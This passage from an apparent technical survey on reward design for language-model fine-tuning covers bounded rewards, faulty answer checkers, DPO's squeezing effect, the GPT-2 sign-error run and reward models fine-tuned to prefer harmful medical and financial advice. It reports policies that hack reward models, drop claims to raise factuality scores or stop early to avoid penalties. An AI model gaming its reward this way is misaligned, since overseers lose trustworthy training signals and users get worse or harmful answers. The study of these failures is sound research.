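| Rescale between running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
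| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8 | 5.06 | 1,207 |

The sigmoid version of the reward is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the answer's score and r_ref is the score of an answer from the reference policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that the new answer beats the reference answer, so the reward stays between 0 and 1 however high or low r is.

The failures in the table are ordinary reward hacking, so they are better evidence about high scores than about low ones. Clipping failed even though it limits both high and low scores, perhaps because the running mean rises with the policy's scores, which raises the upper limit too. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the reward reduced the hacking.

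The log-sigmoid result is the closest the study comes to testing the effect of very low scores. Log-sigmoid levels off for high scores but has no lower limit, so an answer 10.7 points below the reference gets a reward of about −10.7. Log-sigmoid did much worse than the sigmoid, but the two versions also used different reference scores, so the missing lower limit may not be why.

Bounded rewards lose information about bad answers. Raising a score from half a point below the reference to half a point above it increases the sigmoid reward by 0.245, but raising it from six points below to five increases the reward by only 0.004. A policy that starts with very poor answers would get little guidance for improving them. Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that grows quickly at low scores because they found that region safer to optimize, but the sigmoid grows fastest near the reference, where training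 normally starts.

Rescaling by the running minimum has another weakness, because one extremely low score can set the minimum for the rest of training. If the maximum is 1.0 and the minimum drops from 0.4 to −10, the rescaled difference between scores of 1.0 and 0.6 shrinks from 0.67 to 0.04.

Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit to a more stable critic. They repeated the comparison with other language models. Under PPO, a 9-billion-parameter policy trained on unshaped scores began to hack the reward after about 1,500 steps. After about 2,600 steps, even its learned score collapsed, and its win rate fell to zero. The policy trained with the sigmoid remained stable. The sigmoid helped less under GRPO, which has no critic, and its benefit was less clear for one model that was stable without it. Fu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the variance of the reward total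 that the critic has to predict, but with their discount factor of 0.999, that limit is one million, which is too loose to explain the result.

### Checkers that reject correct answers

Moderate penalties, like extreme scores, can be a problem if they repeatedly fall on outputs that don't deserve them, as when a checker rejects correct answers to maths problems.

According to *Checking the Checkers*, at least 99% of the maths answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but on average they accept only 86 to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept 35 to 58% of correct answers. *TinyV* examined answers that one such checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct.

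*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) detects these errors without human judges by rewriting a reference answer in a mathematically equivalent form. Any checker that rejects the new version has made a mistake. The survey reports that four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one configuration, differences in spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on the formats it was supposed to handle.

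GRPO gives a false rejection the most weight when every answer in the group is correct. If a perfect checker scores eight correct answers, they all get 1, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. If the checker wrongly rejects one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight, and the other seven get +0.38. The whole update then comes from the checker's mistake. If a checker wrongly rejects 10.4% of correct answers, the rate that the survey gives for one standard maths test, false rejections would affect 58% of such groups. The true figure is probably lower, because checkers tend to make the same error on several answers to a prompt.

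On hard prompts, false rejections instead remove useful updates. If only one of eight answers is correct and the checker rejects it, all eight get 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The survey describes a model-based checker that, without reference answers, rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. If other checkers behave similarly, they remove the most training signal on problems where correct answers are already rare.

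The overall cost in training is moderate. If errors are random, theory predicts that learning slows by the factor

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

With no false acceptances and 10.4% false rejections, J is about 0.9. J gives both kinds of error equal weight, but false rejections lowered scores less in a code-generation experiment. With J fixed at 0.3, policies scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when the checker was correct.

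Developers can recover part of the loss by checking rejected answers a second time. *TinyV* uses a small language model for this, which raised the trained policy's average score from 51.8 to 54.5 and made each training step 6% slower. But a second checker can also wrongly accept answers, which is the more harmful kind of error, and *TinyV* does not report how often its checker does this.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), Cai and colleagues instead correct the update. They send about 10% of rejected answers to a small language model to estimate the rate of false rejections, then adjust the advantages accordingly. They do this after GRPO's normalization because normalization would otherwise cancel the adjustment. According to the survey, the score was 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it when false rejections depended on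 format, but the gain with real checkers was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### Retreat to safe answers

A penalty can distort the policy even when the checker scores every answer correctly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, studied a reward intended to stop language models from making things up. An answer gets 1 if an AI judge finds support for every factual sentence in a given document or in general knowledge, and 0 if any factual sentence lacks support.

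This reward favors short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 16 claims earns 0.44 on average and one with two claims earns 0.90. The policy can raise its reward by leaving out claims, starting with its lowest-confidence ones, and the reward does not penalize it for omitting what the user asked for.

Wang and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion. They also tested a reward based on a checklist of points that a good answer should cover, and a combined reward:

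0.5 × (all sentences supported) + 0.4 × (checklist coverage) + 0.1 × (judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model).

| Model and reward | Fully supported answers (%) | Checklist coverage (%) | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Qwen, support only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen, checklist only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
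| Qwen, combined | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek, before training | 20.6 | 36.4 | 19.4 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek, support only | 51.2 | 16.3 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek, checklist only | 14.9 | 52.8 | 34.5 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek, combined | 38.2 | 46.1 | 17.8 | 5.8 |

With the support-only reward, both models gave more fully supported answers but made fewer claims and covered less of the checklist. Much of the improvement may have come from making fewer claims. Based on the DeepSeek model's figures before training, about 92% of its claims had support, if claims are independent. At that rate, cutting the number of claims from 19.4 to 8.6 would raise the share of fully supported answers to about 50%, which would account for almost all of the measured increase. For Qwen, fewer claims would account for a little over half of the increase. These estimates are rough because the figures average over four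 different tests.

These results come from runs with a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. Wang's team added it because, in early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. The retreat would probably have been stronger without the penalty.

Such a penalty can have the side effect of giving bad answers a positive advantage under GRPO. Suppose seven answers in a group contain unsupported sentences and get 0, while the eighth breaks the format rule and gets −0.2. The seven then have an advantage of +0.38 each, and the eighth has −2.65. A penalty of −200 would produce the same numbers because the other rewards are all equal.

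The combined reward reduces the incentive to say less because it also rewards coverage. In the earlier example, suppose the long answer covers every required point and the short one covers an eighth of them. Required points account for at most 80% of the coverage score in the study's formula, so without the preference term the long answer scores 0.54 on average and the short one 0.49. But support is less reliable than with the support-only reward, although both models still gave more fully supported answers than before training.

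### Why negative step rewards favor ending early

In the previous examples, each answer got one reward. When an agent gets a reward for every step, it can also avoid penalties by taking fewer steps. Suppose each step gives −0.1, and completing a ten-step task gives an additional 0.5. An agent that completes the task gets −0.5 in total, which is worse than the −0.1 it would get by quitting after the first step.

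Adding 0.2 to the reward for every step reverses the preference, because completing the task then gives 1.5 and quitting gives 0.1. In general, adding a constant c to each step changes the total for an episode with T steps by c × T. This favors longer episodes if c is positive and shorter ones if it is negative. With a large enough shift, the agent gains by delaying. At 0.1 per step, taking 20 steps to finish the ten-step task would earn 2.5 instead of 1.5.

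Each complete answer gets one reward regardless of its length, so adding a constant to the reward changes every answer's reward by the same amount. GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group average, and PPO's critic can learn to predict it.

Using a reward model's scores as step rewards is risky because the model's zero point is arbitrary. If stopping gives a reward of zero, an agent would tend to stop early when the scores are mostly negative and continue indefinitely when they are mostly positive. Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the number of steps, or by giving an agent that stops early a penalty for the steps it skipped.

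Normalization doesn't always remove the incentive to stop early. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step. It normalizes the step scores across all the outputs in a group, then gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. If one solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and another stops after two steps with 0.9 and 0.9, the raw totals are 2.4 and 1.8, which favor the complete solution. After normalization, 0.9 becomes 0.71 and 0.3 becomes −1.41, so the first token of the complete solution gets −1.41 and the first token of the unfinished one gets +1.41. Training therefore favors stopping before the difficult steps, even though every original score was positive. Adding a constant to every step score would not help, because normalization removes it.

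Two common settings instead favor longer bad answers. The original GRPO loss divides each output's contribution by its length. With an advantage of −1, each token in a 100-token answer gets a push of −0.01, while each token in a 1,000-token answer gets only −0.001. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies this as one reason wrong answers grow longer during training, and reports the same division in five popular implementations of PPO. In its experiments, removing both this division and the division by the standard deviation made wrong answers substantially shorter.

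The other setting is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Fu and colleagues used 0.999. At that value, a final reward of −1 counts as −0.90 from the start of a 100-token answer and −0.61 from the start of a 500-token answer, so the longer answer looks better, whereas a final reward of +1 makes the shorter answer look better. A constant shift can therefore matter even for single answers if training discounts rewards and the shift changes their sign.

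## Where probability goes when an output is pushed down

A policy's probabilities for all possible outputs to a prompt add up to 1, so penalizing one output moves probability to others. Penalizing a bad output can also lower the probability of good ones, while the output that was already most likely gains probability.

### One step against one output

A softmax turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

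Suppose training takes a gradient step to lower the log-probability of output k, which is z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j). Its derivative is 1 − p_k with respect to its own logit and −p_i with respect to any other logit. A step of size η therefore changes the logits as follows:

- the penalized logit falls by η · (1 − p_k);
- every other logit rises by η · p_i, in proportion to that output's own probability.

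Pushing down output k also raises the logits of the other outputs, because this enlarges the softmax denominator and so makes k less likely. Raising the logit of the most probable of these outputs enlarges the denominator fastest.

The table shows the effect of single steps of size 1 in the four-output example. For comparison, the second column of numbers shows what would happen if D's logit fell by the same amount and the other logits did not change.

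| Output | Start | Only D's logit falls | Step against D | Step against B | Step for A and against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, excellent | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.069 | 0.121 | 0.233 |
| B, mediocre | 0.600 | 0.604 | 0.685 | 0.442 | 0.515 |
| C, poor but fluent | 0.290 | 0.292 | 0.243 | 0.426 | 0.249 |
| D, gibberish | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Average true reward | 0.185 | 0.192 | 0.220 | 0.074 | 0.312 |

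The step against D penalizes only gibberish, but A loses almost a third of its probability. B gains 0.085, eleven times what D loses, and most of that comes from A and C. The average true reward still rises, because C loses more than A does. But after five such steps B has 97% of the probability and A has 0.4%, so the policy has nearly stopped producing its best answer. B also gained probability under the policy gradient, but that was because its reward was above average, whereas the step against D doesn't use B's reward.

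For small steps, an output other than k gains probability only if

p_i + p_k > Σ_j p_j².

The right-hand side is 0.454 in the example. When the step is against D, an output gains only if its probability is above 0.444, and only B meets that threshold. When the step is against B, every other output gains. Pushing down an improbable output therefore concentrates the distribution, while pushing down the most probable one spreads it out. The right-hand side also grows as the distribution becomes more peaked, so each step against an improbable output makes the next one more lopsided.

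### Direct Preference Optimization and its implicit reward

Some training methods push harder on improbable outputs than others. Under the exact policy gradient, D's contribution is its probability times its advantage, which is only −0.012 at the start. The rises in the other logits also cancel, because the probability-weighted advantages sum to zero.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works differently. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

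r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every output to a prompt, so it disappears from comparisons. The first term is the implicit reward, a score that the policy itself defines. DPO puts it into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons:

loss = −average of log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))).

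In DPO, an output's implicit reward is negative if training has made the output less likely than it was under the reference policy. The output with the lowest reward is the one whose probability has fallen by the largest factor.

DPO's gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both with strength β · σ(−margin), where the margin is the gap between their implicit rewards. This strength depends on how far the probabilities have moved since the start of training, not on how small they are. If D is the rejected answer and its probability drops from 1% to one in a million while the preferred answer's stays constant, DPO's push on D weakens by only 43% with β = 0.1. With the same advantage, a policy-gradient push would become 10,000 times weaker on average, because the policy would sample D 10,000 times less often.

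Reinforcement learning on sampled outputs is less prone to this problem but can still have it, because training sometimes samples an improbable output and pushes it down at full strength. *SPS* (2026) argues that penalizing low-probability sequences sharpens a language model's distribution in this setting too. But improbable outputs are rarely sampled, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset trains on the same rejected answers in every pass.

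### The squeezing effect in language models

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this concentration the squeezing effect and used it to explain why long DPO training makes even the preferred answers less likely. Ren (2025) develops the argument further in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*.

The experiments used 5,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets and language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate the preferred answers through supervised fine-tuning, then trained with DPO. Ren tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer, including rephrasings, answers to other prompts and random words. After prolonged DPO training, both the preferred and rejected answers had become less likely. The probability of random answers, which resemble neither, also fell much faster than during supervised fine-tuning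 at the same learning rate.

One tracked sequence rose in probability. Ren built it by taking, at each position in the preferred answer, the token to which the model gave the highest probability. Each token was predicted from the preferred answer's earlier words instead of the sequence's own, so the sequence may not be fluent and the model wouldn't necessarily write it. Its rise shows that the next-token distributions became more peaked. Ren connects this with the repetitive text that models sometimes produce after DPO, such as thanking the user over and over.

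This explanation is difficult to apply to DPO, which pairs each push down with a push up. When the logits are independent, as in the last column of the table, a pair raises A's logit by exactly 1, lowers D's by exactly 1, and leaves those of B and C unchanged because the two pushes cancel. A's probability more than doubles. A single pair should therefore cause no squeezing, as Ren acknowledges.

Ren replies that the cancellation holds only where both answers share a context. If one begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the two pushes act on the same distribution at the second word but on different ones after that. The upward pushes then raise the probability of many different plausible continuations, while the downward pushes all move probability to whichever token is currently most likely. A small simulation with a 16-token vocabulary and random sequences supports this. Training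 on positive sequences alone flattened the next-token distributions, and adding negative sequences of the same length made them more peaked.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how large the losses can be. With a 410-million-parameter model on one of the same datasets, DPO changed the average log-probabilities as follows:

| Tracked text | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
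| Preferred answers | −11.9 |
| Rejected answers | −26.4 |
| Unrelated answers | −24.8 or −27.6 (the paper gives both) |
| Sequence of most likely tokens | +5.9 |

A fall of 11.9 in log-probability makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely. The unrelated answers fell about as much as the rejected ones, although none of them had been rejected in any comparison. The training went well by DPO's measure, because the gap between preferred and rejected answers grew by 14.5.

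The effect varies a lot between models. On the same data, preferred answers lost 6.2 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 0.06 with a LLaMA model of the same size. On the second dataset, the LLaMA model's preferred answers gained 1.1. Squeezing is a risk of DPO, but model size alone doesn't predict it.

### Outputs that share features

A preferred answer can also lose probability for reasons other than concentration on the favourite. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers, so effects could not accumulate across later tokens or other examples. The preferred token's probability still dropped by between 0.21 and 0.96.

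A language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of a vector h, which summarizes the text so far, and the token's own vector W. To raise "No" above "Never", training moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never, which also raises the logit of every other token whose vector points the same way.

Suppose a single number represents how strongly each output expresses agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +1, which points toward agreement. A step of size 1 in that direction raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2.

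| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes (not compared) | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The odds of "No" over "Never" improve from 17 to 46, as the comparison demands, but the lost probability goes to the opposite answer. (Training also changes the W lists, which this version leaves out.)

Razin and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models. When they trained a one-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and versions of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. Even a larger fall can be harmless if the probability moves to tokens with the same meaning. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Razin and colleagues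 call the first kind of displacement catastrophic and the second benign.

In one experiment, training a Llama model to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety test from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

For whole answers, they derive a measure of when displacement is likely. Let H⁺ be the sum of the h lists over the preferred answer's tokens and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score, which they call CHES, is

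⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖².

The first term reflects how strongly pushing down the rejected answer also lowers the preferred one, and the second reflects how strongly pushing up the preferred answer raises it. A high score means the preferred answer's probability is more likely to fall. Mouiche and Bahi obtain a condition of the same form for a single small DPO step, with gradients in place of the h lists.

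Similarity between the two compared answers and squeezing can both operate at once, and each explains something the other doesn't. Squeezing across many examples can't explain why probability falls when training on one prompt with one-token answers. Similarity doesn't obviously explain why random word strings also become less likely, since they resemble neither answer.

### Answers nobody compared

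Probability can also move to answers that appear in no comparison. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) gives a minimal example with three possible answers. The data contain two comparisons between the first and second answers, and each answer wins once. The DPO loss is lowest whenever training leaves the odds between these two unchanged. If the reference policy gives them equal probability, a policy that gives each 50% reaches the minimum, and so does one that moves virtually all its probability to the third answer and splits the rest equally between the first two.

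An ordinary reward model has the same gap in its data, but it scores each new output that the policy produces during training and may give a bad one a low score. Standard DPO never samples from the policy, so its training would be the same even if the third answer were gibberish.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues built a small decision tree with three choices at each step and a single comparison between two paths. They trained a network on the preferred path, then applied DPO and two related methods. All three lowered the probability of both compared paths and gave substantial probability to some paths that were not in the data.

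The same team found that the quality of language models' output can fall during such training. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. With a weak constraint on drifting from the reference policy, win rates peaked after about a quarter of the data and then declined. These results show overoptimization, but they don't show which answers gained probability, so they can't establish that uncompared answers caused the decline.

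A fall in the probability of preferred answers does not by itself indicate failure. The reference policy has usually been trained to imitate those answers, so its own outputs resemble them. The average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's outputs equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. If the preferred answers had exactly the same distribution as those outputs, any change to the policy would lower their average log-probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes another analysis that reaches the same conclusion. In the summarization experiments, win rates rose at first as the preferred answers lost probability, then declined.

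### When pushing down helps

Penalties on bad outputs are most useful when those outputs are common. Suppose a policy answers a maths problem with one particular mistake 70% of the time, correctly 20% of the time, and with some other mistake 10% of the time. One step of size 1 against the common mistake lowers its probability to 59% and raises the correct answer's to 28%. The most likely output can't absorb the freed probability here because it is the one being penalised. Where the probability goes still matters. In the earlier step against B, C gained far more than A, and the average true reward fell.

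Methods that sample from the current policy penalize common outputs more often than rare ones. Ren suggests this is why DPO variants that collect comparisons on fresh samples often beat standard DPO.

Experiments with GRPO, which normalizes rewards within a group of sampled answers, test the value of penalties more directly. Ren reports a trial on 40 maths questions with eight sampled answers each. For most questions, one large update that ignored the wrong answers raised the probability of the correct ones more than standard GRPO did. But in full training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, the version without penalties averaged 39.8% accuracy on five tests, compared with 41.1% for standard GRPO. The difference is small, but it suggests that raising the probability of sampled correct answers is not enough.

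Part of the damage from penalties comes from applying them to whole answers. In one example, a model has to count the odd primes below 30. It lists the primes correctly but omits 29 when it picks out the odd ones, so it answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO lowers the probability of every token in the answer, including the correct steps that also appear in correct answers. Ren and colleagues developed a method that estimates which tokens in wrong answers resemble tokens in correct ones and weakens the penalty on those. It raised average accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five comparisons with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Some of this may be noise, since a single extra correct answer on the hardest test accounts for most of the 0.8-point gain.

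### Corrections for preference training

Some corrections change the data. Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusals by removing comparisons with a high CHES score. This worked better than adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred answers.

Ren ran supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more probable, so pushing them down later causes less squeezing. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model beat the standard one in 47% of comparisons before DPO, 69% after four passes of DPO and 67% after six. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47%, 60% and 54%. The method is risky if the rejected answers are dangerous, because the model first learns to produce them.

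Other corrections change the loss. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, blames squeezing on "easy negatives", rejected answers that add little to the loss but still produce too large a gradient. Mouiche and Bahi reduce the push on such answers with a gate. They multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio in the DPO loss by

g = σ(50 · (s − 0.10)),

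where s is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. At s = 0.2 the gate is 0.99 and has almost no effect. At s = 0.1 it halves the push, and near zero it removes more than 99% of it. The gate also helps the preferred answer indirectly. DPO's pushes on both answers fade as the margin grows, and a smaller rejected term slows that growth, so the push up lasts longer.

The table compares the gate with other methods on the 410-million-parameter model. DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term for all examples on the same schedule. IPO trains toward a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO moves each implicit reward toward a fixed target.

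| Method | Growth in margin | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Fine-tuning on both answers first | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| DPO with the gate | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

(The margin in the second row doesn't match the paper's separate figures for preferred and rejected answers, which imply 11.06.)

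The gate preserves unrelated answers best, but IPO and Cal-DPO achieve much of the improvement without one by giving training a stopping point. Fine-tuning on both answers did not keep the preferred answers from losing probability. Ren's win rates don't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies measured different things. A model can write better answers while the answers in its dataset become less likely.

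There is less evidence that the gate improves what a model writes. On 30 prompts, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated versions in all 32 comparisons, with win rates between 52.0% and 68.7%. But with only 30 prompts, chance can easily shift a win rate by 9 points, and the 32 comparisons reused the same prompts. The summarization experiments provide some independent support for IPO, which was less prone to overoptimization than DPO and led to little or no overoptimization in the largest model.

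## When training runs toward the minimum

A reward with the wrong sign pushes the policy toward the lowest scores. This happened by accident at OpenAI during the experiments that Ziegler and colleagues published in 2019.

### The GPT-2 sign error

The team was training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. It told labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and not to choose it, even if its tone was positive.

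Ziegler and colleagues report that they introduced a bug while reorganizing their code that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy then optimized for negative sentiment but still stayed close to natural language. It quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocuous the passage it was continuing. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only after training had finished.

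Their account is a single paragraph without any code, and one detail is confusing. A flipped KL penalty should reward the policy for moving away from natural language, yet this policy stayed close to it. Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a 2024 video script posted under that pseudonym, offers a plausible explanation. The policy trains on a combined reward,

R = score − β · log(π/π_ref).

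Suppose the bug flipped the sign of the penalty inside this formula and also the sign of the whole formula. The two flips of the penalty cancel, but the score flips only once:

−(score + β · log(π/π_ref)) = −score − β · log(π/π_ref).

This matches what the policy did, but it is a conjecture, since OpenAI has not published the details.

Labelers were probably reading the policy's output while it trained. Ziegler and colleagues say any labeler could have stopped the run if there had been a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers halt the production line. OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives a typical delay of about 30 minutes between generating a sample and getting its label back.

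If the run did collect labels as it went, the new labels would have made the problem worse. Repeated labeling can correct a reward model's mistakes, but the mistake here was the reversed sign. In that setup, the team retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, and some comparisons contained two continuations from the original model and two from the current policy. Labelers who followed their instructions would have picked a continuation from the original model, which would have trained the reward model to score explicit text even lower. With the sign reversed, the policy would then have had a stronger incentive to write explicit text.

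The same comparisons could have triggered an alarm. A labeler choosing at random would pick the original model's text half the time, and would pick it 20 times in a row about once in a million. A graph of the training reward might not have revealed the problem, because a reversed reward rises as the output gets worse.

### One reversed sign or two

According to Ziegler and colleagues, flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text. In the four-output example, the optimal policy depends heavily on the sign of the penalty, as the table shows for β = 0.5.

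| Output | Correct signs | Only the score reversed | Score and penalty reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, excellent | 0.339 | 0.012 | 0 |
| B, mediocre | 0.612 | 0.235 | 0 |
| C, poor but fluent | 0.049 | 0.688 | 0 |
| D, gibberish | 0.0006 | 0.065 | 1 |
| Average true reward | 0.56 | −0.30 | −1.0 |

When only the score is reversed, the penalty still favors outputs that the reference policy often produces. C starts 29 times as probable as D, and D's lower score isn't enough to overcome that difference.

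When both signs are reversed, the policy maximizes

−(average score) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average score is a linear function of the policy's probabilities and the KL divergence is a convex one, which means that a mixture of two policies never has a higher divergence than the average of the two. The whole objective is therefore convex, and its maximum lies at a policy that gives all its probability to one output. For a policy that produces only output y, the objective equals

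−r(x, y) + β · log(1/π_ref(y|x)).

This comes to 0.15 for A, −0.14 for B, 1.12 for C and 3.30 for D. D has the highest value because it has the lowest score and is the rarest.

In the real task, the rarest continuation has a probability of at most 10⁻¹¹³ under the reference policy. With β = 0.1, its second term is at least 26 points, while the normalized scores had a standard deviation of only 1. The optimal policy would therefore write some extremely improbable string, almost regardless of its score.

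Training doesn't necessarily reach this optimum. In the four-output example, exact gradient steps from the reference policy end at C, because C gains probability fastest and a reversed penalty rewards outputs that have already become more probable. But there are far more incoherent strings than fluent ones for a language model to drift into, and with a reversed penalty nothing pulls it back.

In some runs, Ziegler's team also adjusted β automatically, raising it by up to 2% per update when the KL divergence exceeded a target. With the penalty reversed, a higher β pushes the policy further from the original model, which increases the divergence and raises β again.

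A penalty with the correct sign doesn't guarantee fluent text either. If only the score is reversed and β is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the optimal policy produces D 84% of the time and C 16%. D is more likely than C when β is below about 0.15.

The penalty also allows the policy to specialize in one kind of text. Suppose a fraction s of the reference policy's continuations are sexually explicit, and the trained policy produces only those, in the same relative proportions. Its KL divergence from the reference is then log(1/s). For the sentiment task, the team adjusted β to reach a divergence of 10, which would allow s to be as small as 1 in 22,000. If the faulty run used the same target, the policy could have written only explicit text without exceeding it.

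### If the lowest scores are wrong

Ziegler and colleagues call the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The output was bad by the standard the reward model was meant to learn, because the model had correctly learned to score explicit text low. Language models can write worse things, but the labelers had been told specifically to rate explicit text low.

An error among the reward model's low scores can make a reversed run less harmful. Suppose the reward model gives A, the excellent answer, a false score of −1.0, and only the score's sign is reversed. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy produces A 39% of the time, B 14%, C 42% and D 4%. Its average true reward is 0.20, slightly above the starting policy's 0.185. In ordinary training, the same false score made the policy almost stop producing A.

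If a reward model scores code fragments lowest, as one of the measured models did for longer strings, a reversed run wouldn't necessarily produce anything people would call terrible. The better a score identifies harm, the more dangerous it is when reversed, and researchers in drug discovery have shown that people can also reverse a score on purpose.

### Fine-tuning that inverts a reward model

A reward model can learn reversed preferences even if every sign in the training code is correct. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, swapping the winner and loser in every comparison has the same effect as negating every score. A developer who mixes up the "chosen" and "rejected" columns of a dataset would therefore train the reward model to give higher scores to the responses people rejected.

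Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested how far the effect of a small amount of reversed data spreads. They took two public 8-billion-parameter reward models, originally trained on 26 million comparisons, and trained each on 1,000 more about either medical or financial advice, with the harmful answer marked as better. In one example, a parent asks about a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. The harmful answer plays down the need for a doctor, while the sound one advises having the child seen that day.

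The design ruled out several shortcuts. The two answers in a pair had similar lengths and hedged about equally. The users in the prompts stated no plans or opinions, so the harmful answer couldn't score higher by agreeing with them. About half of the harmful answers recommended a dangerous action, and the rest advised against a necessary one. One language model wrote the training pairs and another wrote the 799 test pairs, so the reward models probably weren't just recognizing a writing style.

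As a control, Puri and Prakash trained on 1,000 medical comparisons in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was marked as better. The table shows the results for the Llama-based reward model. The test pairs cover eight subjects, including law, careers and home safety, and seven of these subjects were new to each version trained on harmful answers.

| | Original | Politeness control | Medical, reversed | Financial, reversed |
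|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice scores higher (% of pairs) | 0 | 9.5 | 87.6 | 97.6 |
| Average lead of the harmful answer (points) | −37.1 | −3.0 | +2.6 | +3.6 |
| Harmful answer to an open-ended question scores higher (%) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 16.9 | 36.9 |

(The paper also gives 95.5% for the financial version's result on advice.)

On the seven new subjects alone, the figures were 86.0% after medical training and 97.3% after financial training. The lowest was 55%, for relationship advice after medical training. The reward model based on Qwen gave similar results over all eight subjects, with 91.5% after medical training and 95.7% after financial training.

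However, the inversion was incomplete. The reward models had learned to prefer plausible bad advice, but not harm in general. Both versions still scored the sound answer higher on most of the open-ended pairs in the last row, which included questions about what the model would do as ruler of the world and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. They also kept most of their accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test. The overall score fell from 83.8% to 78.5% after medical training and 79.0% after financial training, which was still higher than the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9%. On the safety questions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 85.3% and 89.8%, respectively.

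A developer who checked only the benchmark could easily miss the problem. A policy trained on such a reward model might answer most requests well but give confident, harmful advice on some. That would be harder to notice than a policy that writes only explicit text. But Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on their inverted models, so it is unknown how much of the preference would carry over.

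The size of the gaps also matters. Sound answers originally outscored harmful ones by 37 points, but after training, harmful answers outscored sound ones by only about 3. With a fixed β, a 3-point gap pulls the policy much less than a 37-point gap. If the developer rescales the scores to a standard spread or uses GRPO, much of that difference in pull disappears.

#### How the preferences flipped

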